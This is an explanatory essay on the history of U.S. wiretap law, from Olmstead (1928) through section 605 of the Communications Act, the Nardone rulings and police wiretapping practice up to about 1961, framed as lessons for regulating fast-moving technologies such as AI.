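# What the history of wiretap law shows about regulating fast-moving technologies

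## What wiretap law regulates and who makes it

Wiretap law is the set of American rules on who may secretly listen to, record or collect other people's communications, and under what conditions. The name comes from tapping telephone wires, but the law now also covers hidden microphones, email, the numbers a phone dials and the messages that companies keep on their servers. Judges made part of this law by interpreting the Constitution, and Congress and the state legislatures made the rest by passing statutes. The two main federal statutes are the Wiretap Act of 1968 and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), which extended the Wiretap Act to electronic messages and added rules for stored messages and dialling records. *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, names Google, Meta, Verizon and OpenAI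 among the companies whose user data falls under the 1986 rules.

### Four kinds of surveillance

Suppose that the police suspect Anna of robbing a bank. She telephones her friend Ben and tells him, "The money is in the garage."

On a traditional line, Anna's telephone turns her voice into a varying electric current, which travels by wire through the telephone exchange to Ben. A wiretap is a connection to that path. Someone can attach a second pair of wires anywhere between the two telephones, add a headset or recorder, and hear both Anna and Ben without entering either house. Telephone companies now do this electronically for the police, without installing a physical device, according to *Wiretapping*, a guide from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Wiretap Act, the call is a "wire communication," which means a transfer of the human voice at least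 partly by wire, cable or a similar connection.

A bug is a hidden microphone that picks up Anna's words in the room, without any connection to the phone line. It would probably miss Ben's half of the call, but it would catch whatever she said to her husband after hanging up. The Act calls such speech "oral communication" and protects it only where the speaker expects that nobody is intercepting it and the circumstances justify that expectation. Lawyers often conflate taps and bugs. The Brookings commentary describes *Katz v. United States*, the Supreme Court's best-known ruling on electronic eavesdropping, as a wiretapping case, but the computer scientist Bellovin points out in *The Wiretap Act Meets the Internet* that it was about a bug.

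A pen register would show the police that Anna's line had dialled Ben's number, but nothing about the garage. On a landline, each key sends a tone that the phone company's switches need to connect the call, and the device records those digits. As Bellovin notes, it cannot pick up voice. (A "trap and trace device" records the numbers that incoming calls come from.) In 1986 Congress defined the pen register by reference to numbers dialled on "the telephone line to which such device is attached". In 2001 it replaced those words with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*. A program that logs the addresses on Anna's emails can therefore now be a pen register.

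Now suppose that Anna types her sentence in an email instead. The message goes from her computer to an outbound mail server, then to the server that receives Ben's mail, and Ben downloads it from there. Internet providers or employers generally run these servers, and a copy may stay on one of them for years. Police can get that copy without intercepting anything. They serve a legal demand on the provider, whose staff can find the message and hand it over without an officer present. While the police are still seeking the court's permission, they can require the provider to preserve the copy for 90 days, and for 90 more if they ask again. Unlike a tap or a bug, which catches only what people say after it is installed, a demand to a provider can reach what Anna wrote last year, before anyone suspected her.

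Much of the law depends on two distinctions that apply across these methods. The first is between messages in transit and stored messages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022), the Wiretap Act covers messages in transit and the Stored Communications Act, a part of ECPA, covers stored ones. The second distinction is between contents, which the U.S. Code defines as information about a communication's "substance, purport, or meaning", and non-content data. If Anna rings Ben at ten past nine and says "The money is in the garage", her words are contents, while who called whom and when are non-content data. The 1968 definition of contents also included the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication, but Congress removed both in the 1986 amendments.

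### What the Fourth Amendment requires

The constitutional half of wiretap law comes from the Fourth Amendment, a single sentence that the states ratified in 1791. It protects people in "their persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures", and it provides that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause". It does not mention wires, so judges have had to decide how it applies to telephones.

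Most cases depend on whether the police conducted a *search*. Officers who open Anna's garage and look inside have plainly conducted one. It is much less clear whether listening to her telephone line is also a search, and the Supreme Court gave opposite answers in 1928 and 1967. Since *Katz*, judges have usually asked whether the government intruded on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". They have generally found no such expectation in information that a person voluntarily gives to a business, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. As the privacy scholar Solove (2005) explains in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference*, the Amendment places no limits on police activity that is neither a search nor a seizure. A search must be reasonable, which in many circumstances means the police need a warrant first.

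A warrant is a judge's or magistrate's authorisation for one particular search. It is meant to make the police justify the search beforehand to someone outside the investigation. They must show *probable cause*, which Solove, quoting the Supreme Court, describes as "reasonably trustworthy information" that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A hunch about Anna would not be enough, but a report from a witness who saw her carry bank bags into the garage might be.

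The warrant must also be specific about the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized, a requirement lawyers call *particularity*. A warrant for cash in the garage does not let officers take diaries from the bedroom. In a 1927 case, the Court wrote that the rule "prevents the seizure of one thing under a warrant describing another". NC Criminal Law's *Particularly Describing the Evidence to Be Seized under a Search Warrant* (2018) treats this as the Court's most famous account of the rule. Wiretaps fit the requirement badly, because nobody can describe word for word a conversation that has not happened yet, and a tap picks up everyone who uses the line. EPIC makes the related complaint that tapping one person's line also means spying on everyone who calls that person.

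If the police break these rules, the usual remedy is *suppression*, which means the judge keeps the evidence out of the defendant's criminal trial. The Supreme Court created this remedy in 1914. It can be drastic, since a recording of Anna describing the stolen money might be the prosecution's whole case. It also has exceptions. For example, a judge can admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant that later proves defective.

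A defendant can therefore win on one of these points and still lose the case. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's phone-location data from Google. It did not decide whether the warrant was valid. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the good-faith exception will almost certainly apply, in which case the ruling will not help Chatrie, though it matters a good deal for later investigations.

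### Constitutional rules and statutes

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. If Ben's business rival hires a private detective to tap Ben's telephone, the detective has not violated Ben's constitutional rights. Banning private wiretaps therefore takes a statute, and Congress has passed one. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) forbids "any person" to intentionally intercept a wire, oral or electronic communication, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. "Person" includes companies as well as individuals and government employees. The statute makes exceptions, including one for telephone company staff, who may intercept calls when running or protecting the service requires it. Anyone may also record a conversation if they are part of it or one party consents, unless they do so to commit a crime or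 a civil wrong.

Judges make constitutional rules one dispute at a time, and only after somebody brings a case. Legislators can write rules for a whole field before any dispute arises, and can amend them if they turn out badly. They can also set the level of protection separately for each surveillance method, as Congress has done.

A wiretap requires more than probable cause. The judge must also find that normal investigative methods have failed or appear unlikely to succeed or too dangerous to try, and only certain high-ranking officials may apply. Solove, borrowing a phrase from fellow law professor Orin Kerr, calls this a "super" search warrant. In his account, the Wiretap Act has almost entirely replaced the Fourth Amendment as the law that governs wiretapping in practice, because it gives more protection in many circumstances.

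The requirements for a pen register are far lighter. Under the U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2024), a government lawyer or a state officer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. A judge who finds that the applicant has made this certification must issue the order, without weighing the evidence behind the certification. The order lasts up to 60 days.

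Stored messages fall between the two. Under the U.S. Code, police need a warrant to make an email provider hand over the contents of a message that has been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For an older message, they may instead notify the customer and use either a subpoena, which is a demand for evidence that doesn't require probable cause, or a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" indicating that the message is relevant and material to the investigation. The legal protection for Anna's remark about the garage has therefore depended on whether she spoke or typed it and, if she typed it, how long ago she did so.

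Congress may give people more protection than the Constitution does, but not less. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), for example, investigators had obtained a man's phone-location records with a court order that the Stored Communications Act allowed. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant instead, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

### Federal and state law

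Most American police officers work for state and local governments. Solove gives 2005 figures of 796,518 full-time state and local officers and 93,446 federal ones. Until 1949 the Fourth Amendment applied only to federal officers, and the Supreme Court did not require state courts to suppress illegally obtained evidence until 1961. During the first decades of telephone tapping, even a strong constitutional rule would not have applied to most of the people in a position to tap.

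States also have their own wiretap statutes, some stricter than the federal one. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 requires the consent of all parties to many recordings and lets individuals sue. If Ben lives in Los Angeles and tapes a call with Anna without telling her, he may comply with federal law but still owe her damages under California law. Congress deliberately left room for stricter state rules in some provisions. For example, a state court may not issue an order for stored messages under the federal statute if that state's law forbids it.

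### Three questions for the history

Legislatures have to decide how early to regulate a new technology. Americans had been using telephones for about fifty years when the Supreme Court first ruled on wiretapping, and Congress took another forty to pass a statute under which police could obtain a lawful tap. Congress regulated email in 1986, before most people had sent any. Acting early spares people a period without rules, but legislators then have to guess how the technology will develop. According to Brookings, Congress expected the 1986 statute to need updating after a decade or perhaps two, but it has been in force for four.

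A statute that names a specific technology is easier to apply, but Congress may have to amend it later. In 1986 Congress excluded from the definition of wire communication the radio link between a cordless telephone's handset and its base, so owners could look up how the law treated their calls. Congress removed the exclusion eight years later. Broader wording, such as "any transfer of signs, signals, writing", needs less amendment of this kind, but someone, usually a judge, has to decide what it covers.

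Kerr and Solove disagree about what judges should do until the legislature acts, or acts again. Kerr argued in 2004 that while a technology is in flux, courts should "place a thumb on the scale in favor of judicial caution" and consider letting legislatures write the main rules. Solove replied that the statutes Congress wrote are full of gaps, and that the Fourth Amendment's rules are more flexible than Kerr suggested. Their disagreement is about criminal procedure, but legislators and judges now dealing with artificial intelligence face the same three decisions.

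The main dates are these:

| Year | Landmark |
|---|---|
| 1928 | *Olmstead v. United States*, on telephone taps |
| 1934 | The Communications Act |
| 1967 | *Berger v. New York* and *Katz v. United States*, on bugs |
| 1968 | The Wiretap Act |
| 1986 | The Electronic Communications Privacy Act |
| 2018 | *Carpenter v. United States*, on phone-location records |
| 2026 | *Chatrie v. United States*, on geofence warrants (demands for data on phones near a given place) |

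## Olmstead, 1928: the Supreme Court leaves the telephone to Congress

### Tapping and the law before 1928

State legislatures wrote secrecy rules for the telegraph decades before the telephone existed. Operators had to read messages to send them, so the obvious danger was that they would reveal what they read. *Reversing the whispering gallery of Dionysius* (Jepsen, 2014) dates New York's law against operators using or disclosing messages to 1850, and Pennsylvania's to 1851. Outsiders soon learned to intercept messages too. In the Civil War, soldiers on both sides climbed telegraph poles and tapped the lines with hand-held instruments to read the enemy's messages. Swindlers later used the technique in peacetime, for instance to intercept horse-racing results before they reached bookmakers, according to a review in Reason of Brian Hochman's history of wiretapping.

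The police had a stronger reason to tap telephones than telegraphs, because a telegram left a paper copy that a court could demand from the telegraph company, while a call had to be heard as it happened. New York banned telegraph tapping in 1881 and extended the ban to telephones in 1895. That same year, as Jepsen recounts, the New York City police began tapping telephones. With the telephone company's help, they could listen to any call in the city from an office in lower Manhattan. They did not know whether the statute made an exception for them, so they kept the operation secret and never used what they heard as evidence in court. The public learned of it in 1916, after the mayor had the police monitor a Catholic priest who had criticised him and one of the police tappers, himself a Catholic, told a state senate committee. The mayor lost his bid for re-election, but the police continued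 to tap telephones.

By 1928 most states had some law protecting telephone or telegraph messages. In *Motion of counsel for The Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Company*, the telephone companies' lawyers, Rupp, Bracelen and colleagues, counted 28 states that punished wiretapping and 35 that punished disclosing telephone or telegraph messages. At least five of the 28 wiretapping statutes mentioned only telegraph messages, so it was doubtful whether they protected telephone calls.

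Congress had banned telephone tapping once, for nine months. The federal government took over the telephone and telegraph systems during the First World War, and an act of October 1918 made tapping a line without authority punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both. The act applied only while the government ran the systems, which it handed back in July 1919. The Radio Act of 1927 prohibited intercepting and divulging radio messages, but Congress had not replaced the wartime ban on telephone tapping.

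### The Seattle taps

Roy Olmstead sold liquor in Seattle during Prohibition, when the Constitution banned the alcohol trade. According to the opinions in the Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), he and eleven partners employed at least fifty people, including bookkeepers and a lawyer, and kept ships to bring the liquor from British Columbia. Annual sales exceeded $2 million. Customers ordered by telephone from a main office with three lines, and on some days the staff sold 200 cases.

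The business ran on the telephone, which made it an ideal target for a tap. Federal prohibition officers employed an experienced lineman, who tapped eight telephones. He reached the main office's lines in the basement of its building and the partners' home lines in the streets outside, without trespassing on any defendant's property. At least six agents listened without a warrant over nearly five months, and their notes filled 775 typed pages. They heard customers placing orders and Olmstead using contacts in the Seattle police to get his arrested men released. The Federal Judicial Center's *Olmstead v. United States* reports that 91 people were indicted in 1925. The taps were the only evidence against some of those convicted.

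The tapping was itself a crime under a 1909 Washington State statute, which made it a misdemeanour to intercept a message on a telegraph or telephone line.

The justices agreed to consider only whether using these conversations as evidence violated the Fourth Amendment, or the Fifth, which forbids forcing people to testify against themselves. The government conceded that if a wiretap was a search and seizure, this one was unreasonable and the evidence inadmissible. The case therefore depended on whether the agents had searched or seized anything.

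### Taft's argument

Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for five of the nine justices, held that the wiretapping violated neither the Fourth Amendment nor the Fifth. He reasoned that nobody had forced the defendants to talk on the telephone, so they had a Fifth Amendment claim only if the tapping violated the Fourth.

Taft then concluded from the Fourth Amendment's text that a search must be of "material things". He relied on the words "persons, houses, papers, and effects" and the particularity requirement. *Gouled v. United States* (1921) was the awkward precedent for him. In that case, a soldier working for army intelligence pretended to make a friendly visit to a suspect's office and took documents while the suspect was out. The Court found a violation even though the soldier used no force. Taft answered that the soldier had at least entered the office and taken something away,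 and he confined the decision to its facts.

The officers in Seattle had only listened, without entering a house or office or taking anything. Taft also rejected the idea that the wires were an extension of the house, writing that they were no more part of it than "the highways along which they are stretched". In his view, someone who installs a telephone means to send his voice to people outside, and the protection of the house does not cover his voice once it leaves.

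He added that Congress could change this result by making intercepted calls inadmissible in federal criminal trials, but that judges could not adopt that policy by giving the Amendment "an enlarged and unusual meaning".

The Washington statute did not help the defendants either. Under the traditional rule, courts admitted relevant evidence however the police had obtained it. The exception was for evidence obtained by violating the Constitution, and a state legislature could not write rules of evidence for federal courts. Taft pointed out that officers had long joined criminal gangs in disguise and then testified about them. He thought that excluding evidence because the police had behaved unethically would give criminals more immunity than they had ever had.

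### Four dissents

Louis Brandeis wrote the longest dissent, which the Court praised in 2026. He began by noting that the justices had repeatedly allowed Congress to regulate things the framers of the Constitution could not have imagined. If the government's powers could adapt to new conditions, he argued, so must the clauses that protect individuals from it. When the Fourth and Fifth Amendments were adopted, officials could get at a man's secrets only by force, such as by torturing him or breaking into his house, and the framers wrote with those abuses in mind. A wiretap obtained the same secrets without force, and Brandeis expected science to go further. The government might one day reproduce papers in court without removing them from the drawer. He read the Amendments as conferring a "right to be let alone", and said that "every unjustifiable intrusion by the government upon the privacy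 of the individual" violated the Fourth, whatever the means, so it did not matter where the officers had attached their wires.

Brandeis also made an argument that did not rely on the Constitution. Courts refuse to help a litigant who comes to them with "unclean hands", and the government had built its case on its own officers' crimes. He thought a government that broke the law to secure convictions would teach the public to despise the law.

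Oliver Wendell Holmes relied on this second argument alone. He was "not prepared to say" that the Amendments covered the defendants. But he believed the Court was free to choose between two desirable things, catching criminals and keeping the government out of crime, and he preferred to let some criminals escape. It made no difference to him that the officers had broken a Washington State law rather than a federal one.

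Pierce Butler, by contrast, would not discuss the Washington statute, because it fell outside the question the Court had agreed to hear, but he thought the tapping was plainly a search. He relied more on property than Brandeis did. In his view, callers have exclusive use of the wire during a call and their words belong to them, so an officer who taps it interferes with something of theirs to find evidence. Butler would have applied the Amendment to all evils "like and equivalent to" those its words ordinarily cover.

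Harlan Fiske Stone agreed with Holmes and Brandeis, and with Butler on the constitutional question. He added only that the order limiting the argument did not prevent the Court from deciding other points in the case.

Olmstead lost by one vote, but neither ground for ruling in his favor had the support of all four dissenters. Brandeis, Butler and Stone thought the tapping was an unconstitutional search. Brandeis, Holmes and Stone would have refused the evidence because the officers had committed a crime to get it.

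### The sealed letter

Brandeis and the telephone companies believed the Supreme Court had already answered Taft's argument in *Ex parte Jackson* (1878). The Court upheld a federal law against mailing lottery circulars in that case, but Justice Stephen Field also wrote that officials needed a warrant to open a sealed letter in the mail. They could inspect its outward form and weight without one, but otherwise the letter was as protected as if the sender had kept it at home.

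Suppose Anna had put her sentence about the garage in a sealed letter to Ben. Strangers would have carried it from her house along public roads. Police could have opened it at a sorting office without entering her home, but they would have needed a warrant. So neither the lack of an entry nor the message's having left the house can explain why a telephone call should get no protection.

Taft offered two other differences. One was that Congress had made the mail a government monopoly and forbidden people to open each other's letters, while it took "no such care" of telephone messages. This is hard to reconcile with *Jackson*. If the protection of letters came from postal statutes, Congress could remove it by repealing them, but Field had written that no law of Congress could let postal officials invade the secrecy of sealed letters.

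Taft had some historical grounds for regarding the post office as special and for thinking that Congress had made it so. Desai's *Wiretapping before the wires* traces the privacy of letters to the Post Office Act of 1792. Congress chose it as a policy, generations of postal practice led people to see it as part of what the post office was, and Field then wrote it into constitutional law in a passage that was not needed to decide the case. The law of the period treated telegrams differently. But Desai explains where the rule came from and does not say how far judges should extend it, and by 1928 it had been a constitutional rule for fifty years.

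Taft's remaining point was that a letter is a "paper", one of the four things the Amendment lists, and a voice on a wire is not. *Jackson* does not resolve this. Brandeis's best reply was *Boyd v. United States* (1886), where the Court had treated an order to produce an invoice as a search and seizure although no officer had searched. The justices had evidently not kept to the literal meaning of "search", but an invoice, unlike a voice on a wire, is a paper.

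Kerr (2022) gives a different reply in *Katz as Originalism*, a defence of the Court's 1967 decision on bugging a telephone booth. He argues that the thing searched can be the enclosed place where someone is speaking, which is tangible enough, and that the conversation is what the police find there. The telephone companies made nearly the same argument in 1928, when Rupp and colleagues wrote that a wiretapper invades the citizen's house as truly as if he hid inside it. But the argument fits a hidden microphone better than a tap. It would be a stretch to call the Seattle taps a search of Olmstead's house, because they caught only what people said into the telephone, along with the words of whoever was at the other end.

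### Where Brandeis's principle stops

Taft's rule was narrow but easy to apply. It is harder to say what Brandeis's rule leaves out. An officer who follows a suspect down the street intrudes on his privacy to some degree, and so does an informer who befriends him. Taft objected that the Amendment could not be read "to forbid hearing or sight", and cited *Hester v. United States*, where officers had hidden on a man's land and watched him hand over a bottle of whisky. Brandeis answered in a footnote that *Hester* involved voluntary disclosure. But Taft said the same of the Seattle defendants, who had talked freely without knowing that anyone was listening.

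Brandeis limited his formula with the word "unjustifiable" but did not define it, and the government's concession meant that he did not have to. His dissent therefore does not settle whether officers could tap a line if a judge approved it first. The telephone companies wrote that the nature of wiretapping made a warrant for it impossible. Brandeis himself called general warrants, the open-ended search orders that the Fourth Amendment was meant to end, "puny instruments" compared with wiretapping, because a tap exposes everyone who calls or receives a call on the line. Taken strictly, that is an argument against all wiretapping, even with a judge's permission.

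Butler's "like and equivalent" standard gives a firmer boundary. Kerr defends a similar standard, under which judges would look for modern equivalents of the physical entries that people objected to in 1791. Listening to a private call is plausibly equivalent to hiding in the room, but watching someone in the street is not. Kerr accepts that deciding what counts as equivalent takes judgement, so this approach narrows judges' discretion without removing it.

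### Which legislature, and what kind of law

Congress can repeal a statute that works badly but not a constitutional ruling, a practical advantage of legislation that Taft did not mention. But Washington's legislature had already banned exactly what the officers did. The majority put that statute aside and left the matter to Congress, which had let its only ban on telephone tapping lapse nine years earlier. Holmes's dissent shows that the Court had another option, which five justices rejected: it could have refused evidence that officers obtained by breaking a state's wiretap law. That would have respected a legislature's decision and given callers some protection in federal court, without settling whether the Fourth Amendment covered telephone calls.

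The ruling also made the existing statutes less useful. Rupp and colleagues had warned the Court that making wiretapping a crime "will not suffice" if judges went on admitting the evidence. In Seattle, federal officers committed that crime for months, and prosecutors still won convictions. The Department of Justice used the results even though, according to the government's own brief, which Brandeis cited, it "has frowned on" wiretapping.

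From June 1928, federal officers could tap a suspect's telephone without a warrant, for any reason or none, as long as they stayed off the suspect's premises, and federal courts would admit what the officers heard. This remained the rule for six years, until Congress acted.

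## The 1934 ban that did not stop wiretapping, 1934 to 1966

### A radio rule extended to the telephone

In June 1934 Congress passed the Communications Act, which put the telephone, telegraph and radio industries under one new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Section 605 of the Act barred employees who handled a message from revealing it to outsiders without a subpoena or another lawful demand. The rule for everyone else had no such exception. It said that "no person" could, without the sender's permission, "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its existence, contents or meaning "to any person". A wilful violation was a crime.

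Many accounts treat section 605 as Congress's answer to *Olmstead*. The sequence of events suggests this but does not prove it. Taft had told Congress that it could keep intercepted calls out of federal trials, and six years later Congress passed a law that turned out to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted Taft's statement alongside the section when it reviewed this history in *Lee v. Florida* (1968).

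The legislative record does not support the story that Congress wrote section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 to stop wiretapping. Herbert Brownell (1954), in *The Public Security and Wire Tapping*, reported that nobody in the congressional debates had mentioned wiretapping, tap evidence or *Olmstead*. The committee reports described a bill to set up the new commission and to extend to wires an almost identical provision in section 27 of the Radio Act of 1927. Brownell was President Eisenhower's attorney general and wanted Congress to legalise tapping, so he had a motive to play down section 605. But in *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court also found no contemporary legislative history to guide it, though it read the section against the government. In the years after *Olmstead*, members of Congress had introduced several bills to stop federal agents from tapping,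 but all failed. The only restriction to pass was a clause in a 1933 act that forbade tapping to get evidence of Prohibition offences.

Congress probably banned telephone tapping as a by-product of reorganising the regulators. The ban's origin in radio law may also explain the odd phrase "intercept and divulge". Anyone with a receiver can pick up a radio signal meant for someone else, so it makes sense to punish people for repeating what they hear but not for hearing it. That reasoning fits telephones less well, because tapping a line takes a deliberate act.

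### The Nardone rulings

Frank Nardone and three other men stood trial in Manhattan for smuggling alcohol. An investigator read excerpts from 72 tapped telephone conversations, according to Time's *Boards & Bureaus*, and Nardone got three years in prison. In December 1937 the Supreme Court reversed the convictions by seven votes to two.

The government argued that Congress had only re-enacted the radio rule and could not have meant to hamper the detection of crime. Justice Owen Roberts replied that "no person" includes federal agents and that a witness who recites a call in court divulges it. He noted that section 605 let telephone employees answer a subpoena but barred a person who intercepted a call from divulging it to anyone. The government also cited the rule that general words in a statute do not bind the state. Roberts agreed that it would be absurd to apply a speed limit to a policeman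 chasing a criminal, but he saw nothing absurd in applying a wiretap ban to the police, since many people had long thought police wiretapping a grave wrong. He wrote that Congress might have thought it better to let some criminals "go unwhipped of justice" than to have officers use unethical methods.

The dissenters answered that Congress would have used a clearer word than "person" if it had meant to protect the calls of kidnappers and murderers. Roberts had the stronger argument about the statute's wording, but the dissenters had a point about Congress's intentions, since he attributed to Congress a moral judgement that no member is known to have expressed in 1934.

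Prosecutors tried Nardone again and won again, this time without playing the calls to the jury. The trial judge refused to let his lawyers ask how the government had used the calls, and the appeals court agreed, reasoning that section 605 excluded only the intercepted conversation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nardone v. United States* (1939), Justice Felix Frankfurter rejected that reading because it would leave officers free to exploit an illegal tap in every other way. He set out a procedure that judges still recognise. The defendant must first prove that the government tapped unlawfully, and then gets a chance to show that a substantial part of the case against him was "a fruit of the poisonous tree". The government can still use the evidence if it proves that the evidence came from an independent source, or that its connection to the tap is too remote to matter.

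Suppose federal agents tapped Anna's line and heard that the money was in the garage. After the first ruling, they could not repeat her words in a federal trial. After the second, they could not use the money as evidence either, unless they had found it some other way. On the same day as the second ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court (1939) held in *Weiss v. United States* that the ban also covered calls within a single state.

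### "Intercept and divulge"

Neither *Nardone* ruling decided whether a tap was illegal if nobody used it in court. Roberts wrote that the plain words forbade anyone to intercept a telephone message, and Frankfurter referred to "forbidden interceptions", but both cases were about trial evidence. Later writers disagree about what the Court held. The Nation's *What Was the Wiretap?*, a review of Brian Hochman's history, describes the 1937 decision as adopting a blanket ban. The legal annotations in Justia's *Federal Communications Act* say that tapping was lawful as long as the information stayed inside the agency. The second reading is closer to what the justices had to decide, though not to everything they wrote.

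The Justice Department took advantage of the gap by arguing that section 605 created one offence with two parts, so a person broke the law only by both intercepting a message and divulging it. It then argued that an agent who reported a call to his superiors had not divulged anything, which in effect treated the whole federal government as a single person. The first argument is a fair reading of the word "and". The second is much harder to defend, because the ban was on divulging to "any person" and the Court had just given those words their ordinary meaning.

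Its officials changed course several times before reaching this position. The Church Committee's *Final Report* (1976), from a Senate investigation into the intelligence agencies, describes the changes. In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone, who later dissented in *Olmstead*, banned all wiretapping by the department. In 1931 a successor allowed taps in kidnapping, espionage and other major cases, and the department kept authorising them after *Nardone*. Robert Jackson, whose name was on the government's losing brief in the second *Nardone* case, became attorney general in early 1940, and on 15 March he prohibited all wiretapping by the FBI.

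Jackson's order lasted less than three months in practice. On 21 May President Franklin Roosevelt sent him a memorandum agreeing that wiretapping by government agents was in ordinary circumstances "almost bound to lead to abuse of civil rights". But he was convinced the Court had not meant its ruling to cover "grave matters involving the defense of the nation". He authorised Jackson to approve listening devices against people suspected of subversive activities, including spies, and asked him to keep their use to a minimum and limit it as far as possible to aliens. Section 605 had no exception for national defence, and Roosevelt did not cite one.

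Jackson supplied the legal argument the following March, in a letter to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. "Any person, with no risk of penalty, may tap telephone wires", he wrote, and act on what he heard, provided that he did not divulge or publish it. Taken literally, this gave private detectives the same freedom as the FBI. Jackson did hold to the limit on disclosure. According to the summary in *Wiretapping by Members of the Naval Intelligence Service* (Jackson, 1941), he advised the Navy in June 1941 not to adopt the view that it could lawfully record calls on its own telephones for use in prosecutions.

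His successor, Francis Biddle, defended the department's reading by saying that the courts had never defined divulgence, and said he would keep to it until they did. The courts were unlikely to do so soon, because a tap that never produced evidence gave no defendant a reason to challenge it, and the Justice Department, which would have had to prosecute illegal tappers, was doing the tapping. A congressman noted in the House Judiciary Committee's *Wiretapping for National Security* (1953) that the FCC had rejected the department's interpretation, but the rejection had no effect.

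The safeguards in Roosevelt's memorandum soon disappeared. In 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew it, quoting the authorisation but leaving out the sentence about minimising taps and limiting them to aliens. He also asked to extend it to cases "vitally affecting the domestic security, or where human life is in jeopardy". Truman signed, and four years later one of his aides noticed the omission. Staff drafted an order to restore the 1940 terms, but Truman never issued it. The Church Committee thought he had probably widened the policy by accident. The practice was already routine when Truman signed. The FBI had conducted 519 wiretaps and 186 microphone surveillances in 1945.

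### Bugs and the property line

Section 605 covered only wire and radio messages, so it did not apply to hidden microphones. The only federal limit on bugging was the Fourth Amendment, and courts applying it followed *Olmstead* in asking whether officers had physically entered someone's premises.

In *Goldman v. United States* (1942), federal agents investigating a bankruptcy fraud placed a detectaphone, a sensitive listening device, against a suspect's office wall from the room next door. They recorded what he said, including his half of telephone calls. The Court held that this violated neither the Fourth Amendment nor section 605, as Brownell recounts. The agents had not entered the office to hear him, and they had picked up his voice before it reached the telephone wire.

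In *On Lee v. United States* (1952), an old acquaintance wearing a hidden transmitter chatted with On Lee in his laundry in Hoboken, New Jersey, while a federal narcotics agent listened from outside. Jackson, by then a justice, wrote for a majority of five that there had been no trespass because On Lee had let the man in, even though he did not know about the transmitter.

The police lost in *Silverman v. United States* (1961). Officers in Washington suspected gambling in a row house and pushed a microphone attached to a foot-long spike (a "spike mike") through the shared wall from the house next door. The spike touched a heating duct, which carried sound from all over the building. The justices unanimously found a violation because the spike had penetrated the suspects' premises. They declined to reconsider *Goldman* but refused to extend it "by even a fraction of an inch".

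By 1961 the law on Anna's remark about the garage therefore depended on how federal agents had heard it:

| Method, without a warrant | Was it a search? | Could federal prosecutors use her words? |
|---|---|---|
| A tap on the telephone wire in the street | No | No, because of section 605 |
| A microphone pressed against the outside of her wall | No | Yes |
| A visitor with a hidden transmitter | No | Yes |
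| A spike microphone that penetrated her house | Yes | No |

The entry rule had a basis in property law, and it told officers in advance where they could stand. But Anna lost the same privacy whichever side of the wall the microphone was on. The rule gave police a reason to buy more sensitive microphones, which made entry unnecessary. It also left bugging, the more revealing method, less regulated than wiretapping. In *The Wiretapping-Eavesdropping Problem* (1960), Senator Thomas Hennings of Missouri, who chaired a subcommittee on constitutional rights, considered the bug "more insidious" than the tap because it could pick up every private conversation in a home. The entry rule survived until *Katz* in 1967.

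The FBI's internal rules had the same defect. In 1952 the attorney general said that he could not authorise microphones that required a trespass. Two years later, in *Irvine v. California*, the Supreme Court denounced local police for hiding a microphone in a couple's bedroom during a gambling investigation, but let the conviction stand. In response, Herbert Brownell, by then the attorney general, told the FBI to avoid bedrooms where possible but approved microphones, even those requiring a trespass, whenever the national interest required them. He cited no legal authority for this, according to the Church Committee. Agents needed the attorney general's approval for each wiretap but not for each bug, so they could often avoid the paperwork and get equivalent coverage by planting a bug instead. By 1961 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, was bugging "top hoodlums" as well as suspected spies.

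### What police did in the states

In *Schwartz v. Texas* (1952) the Supreme Court held that state courts did not have to follow the *Nardone* rule and could admit tap evidence, even though section 605 also applied to state officers. Some states banned tapping, some allowed it with a court order, and others had no clear law. New York amended its constitution in 1938 to let judges authorise taps.

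The conflict between state and federal law reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Benanti v. United States* (1957). New York police looking for narcotics had tapped a line, as state law allowed. *Criminal Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, recounts that they found untaxed alcohol instead and passed the evidence to federal authorities, who won a conviction. The Court reversed the conviction and held that a state could not authorise what section 605 prohibited. After the ruling, a New York detective with a judge's order could commit a federal crime by presenting his wiretap evidence in court, but the New York court could still use that evidence to convict the defendant.

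Samuel Dash, a former Philadelphia prosecutor, tried to find out what police were actually doing. His 1959 book *The Eavesdroppers*, written with Robert Knowlton and Richard Schwartz, drew on interviews with professional wiretappers. Dash first hired investigators with FBI or state police connections, but they found nothing useful and asked to leave the project. He told Hennings's subcommittee that his team had found illegal wiretapping in every major city it examined. Where the law banned taps, police used them for leads and often hired a private specialist to install them.

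New York City's police and district attorneys obtained 480 wiretap orders in 1952, 338 of them for the police department. Dash estimated that the police alone operated at least 18,000 taps a year and possibly twice that, based on plainclothesmen's accounts and on watching police employees check out the equipment. A former telephone company employee told him that there were ninety illegal taps for every ten with a court order. That ratio would imply only about 3,400 police taps in 1952, a fifth of Dash's lower estimate, and his sources were mostly anonymous. The total is therefore very uncertain, but by either figure most police taps lacked the required court order.

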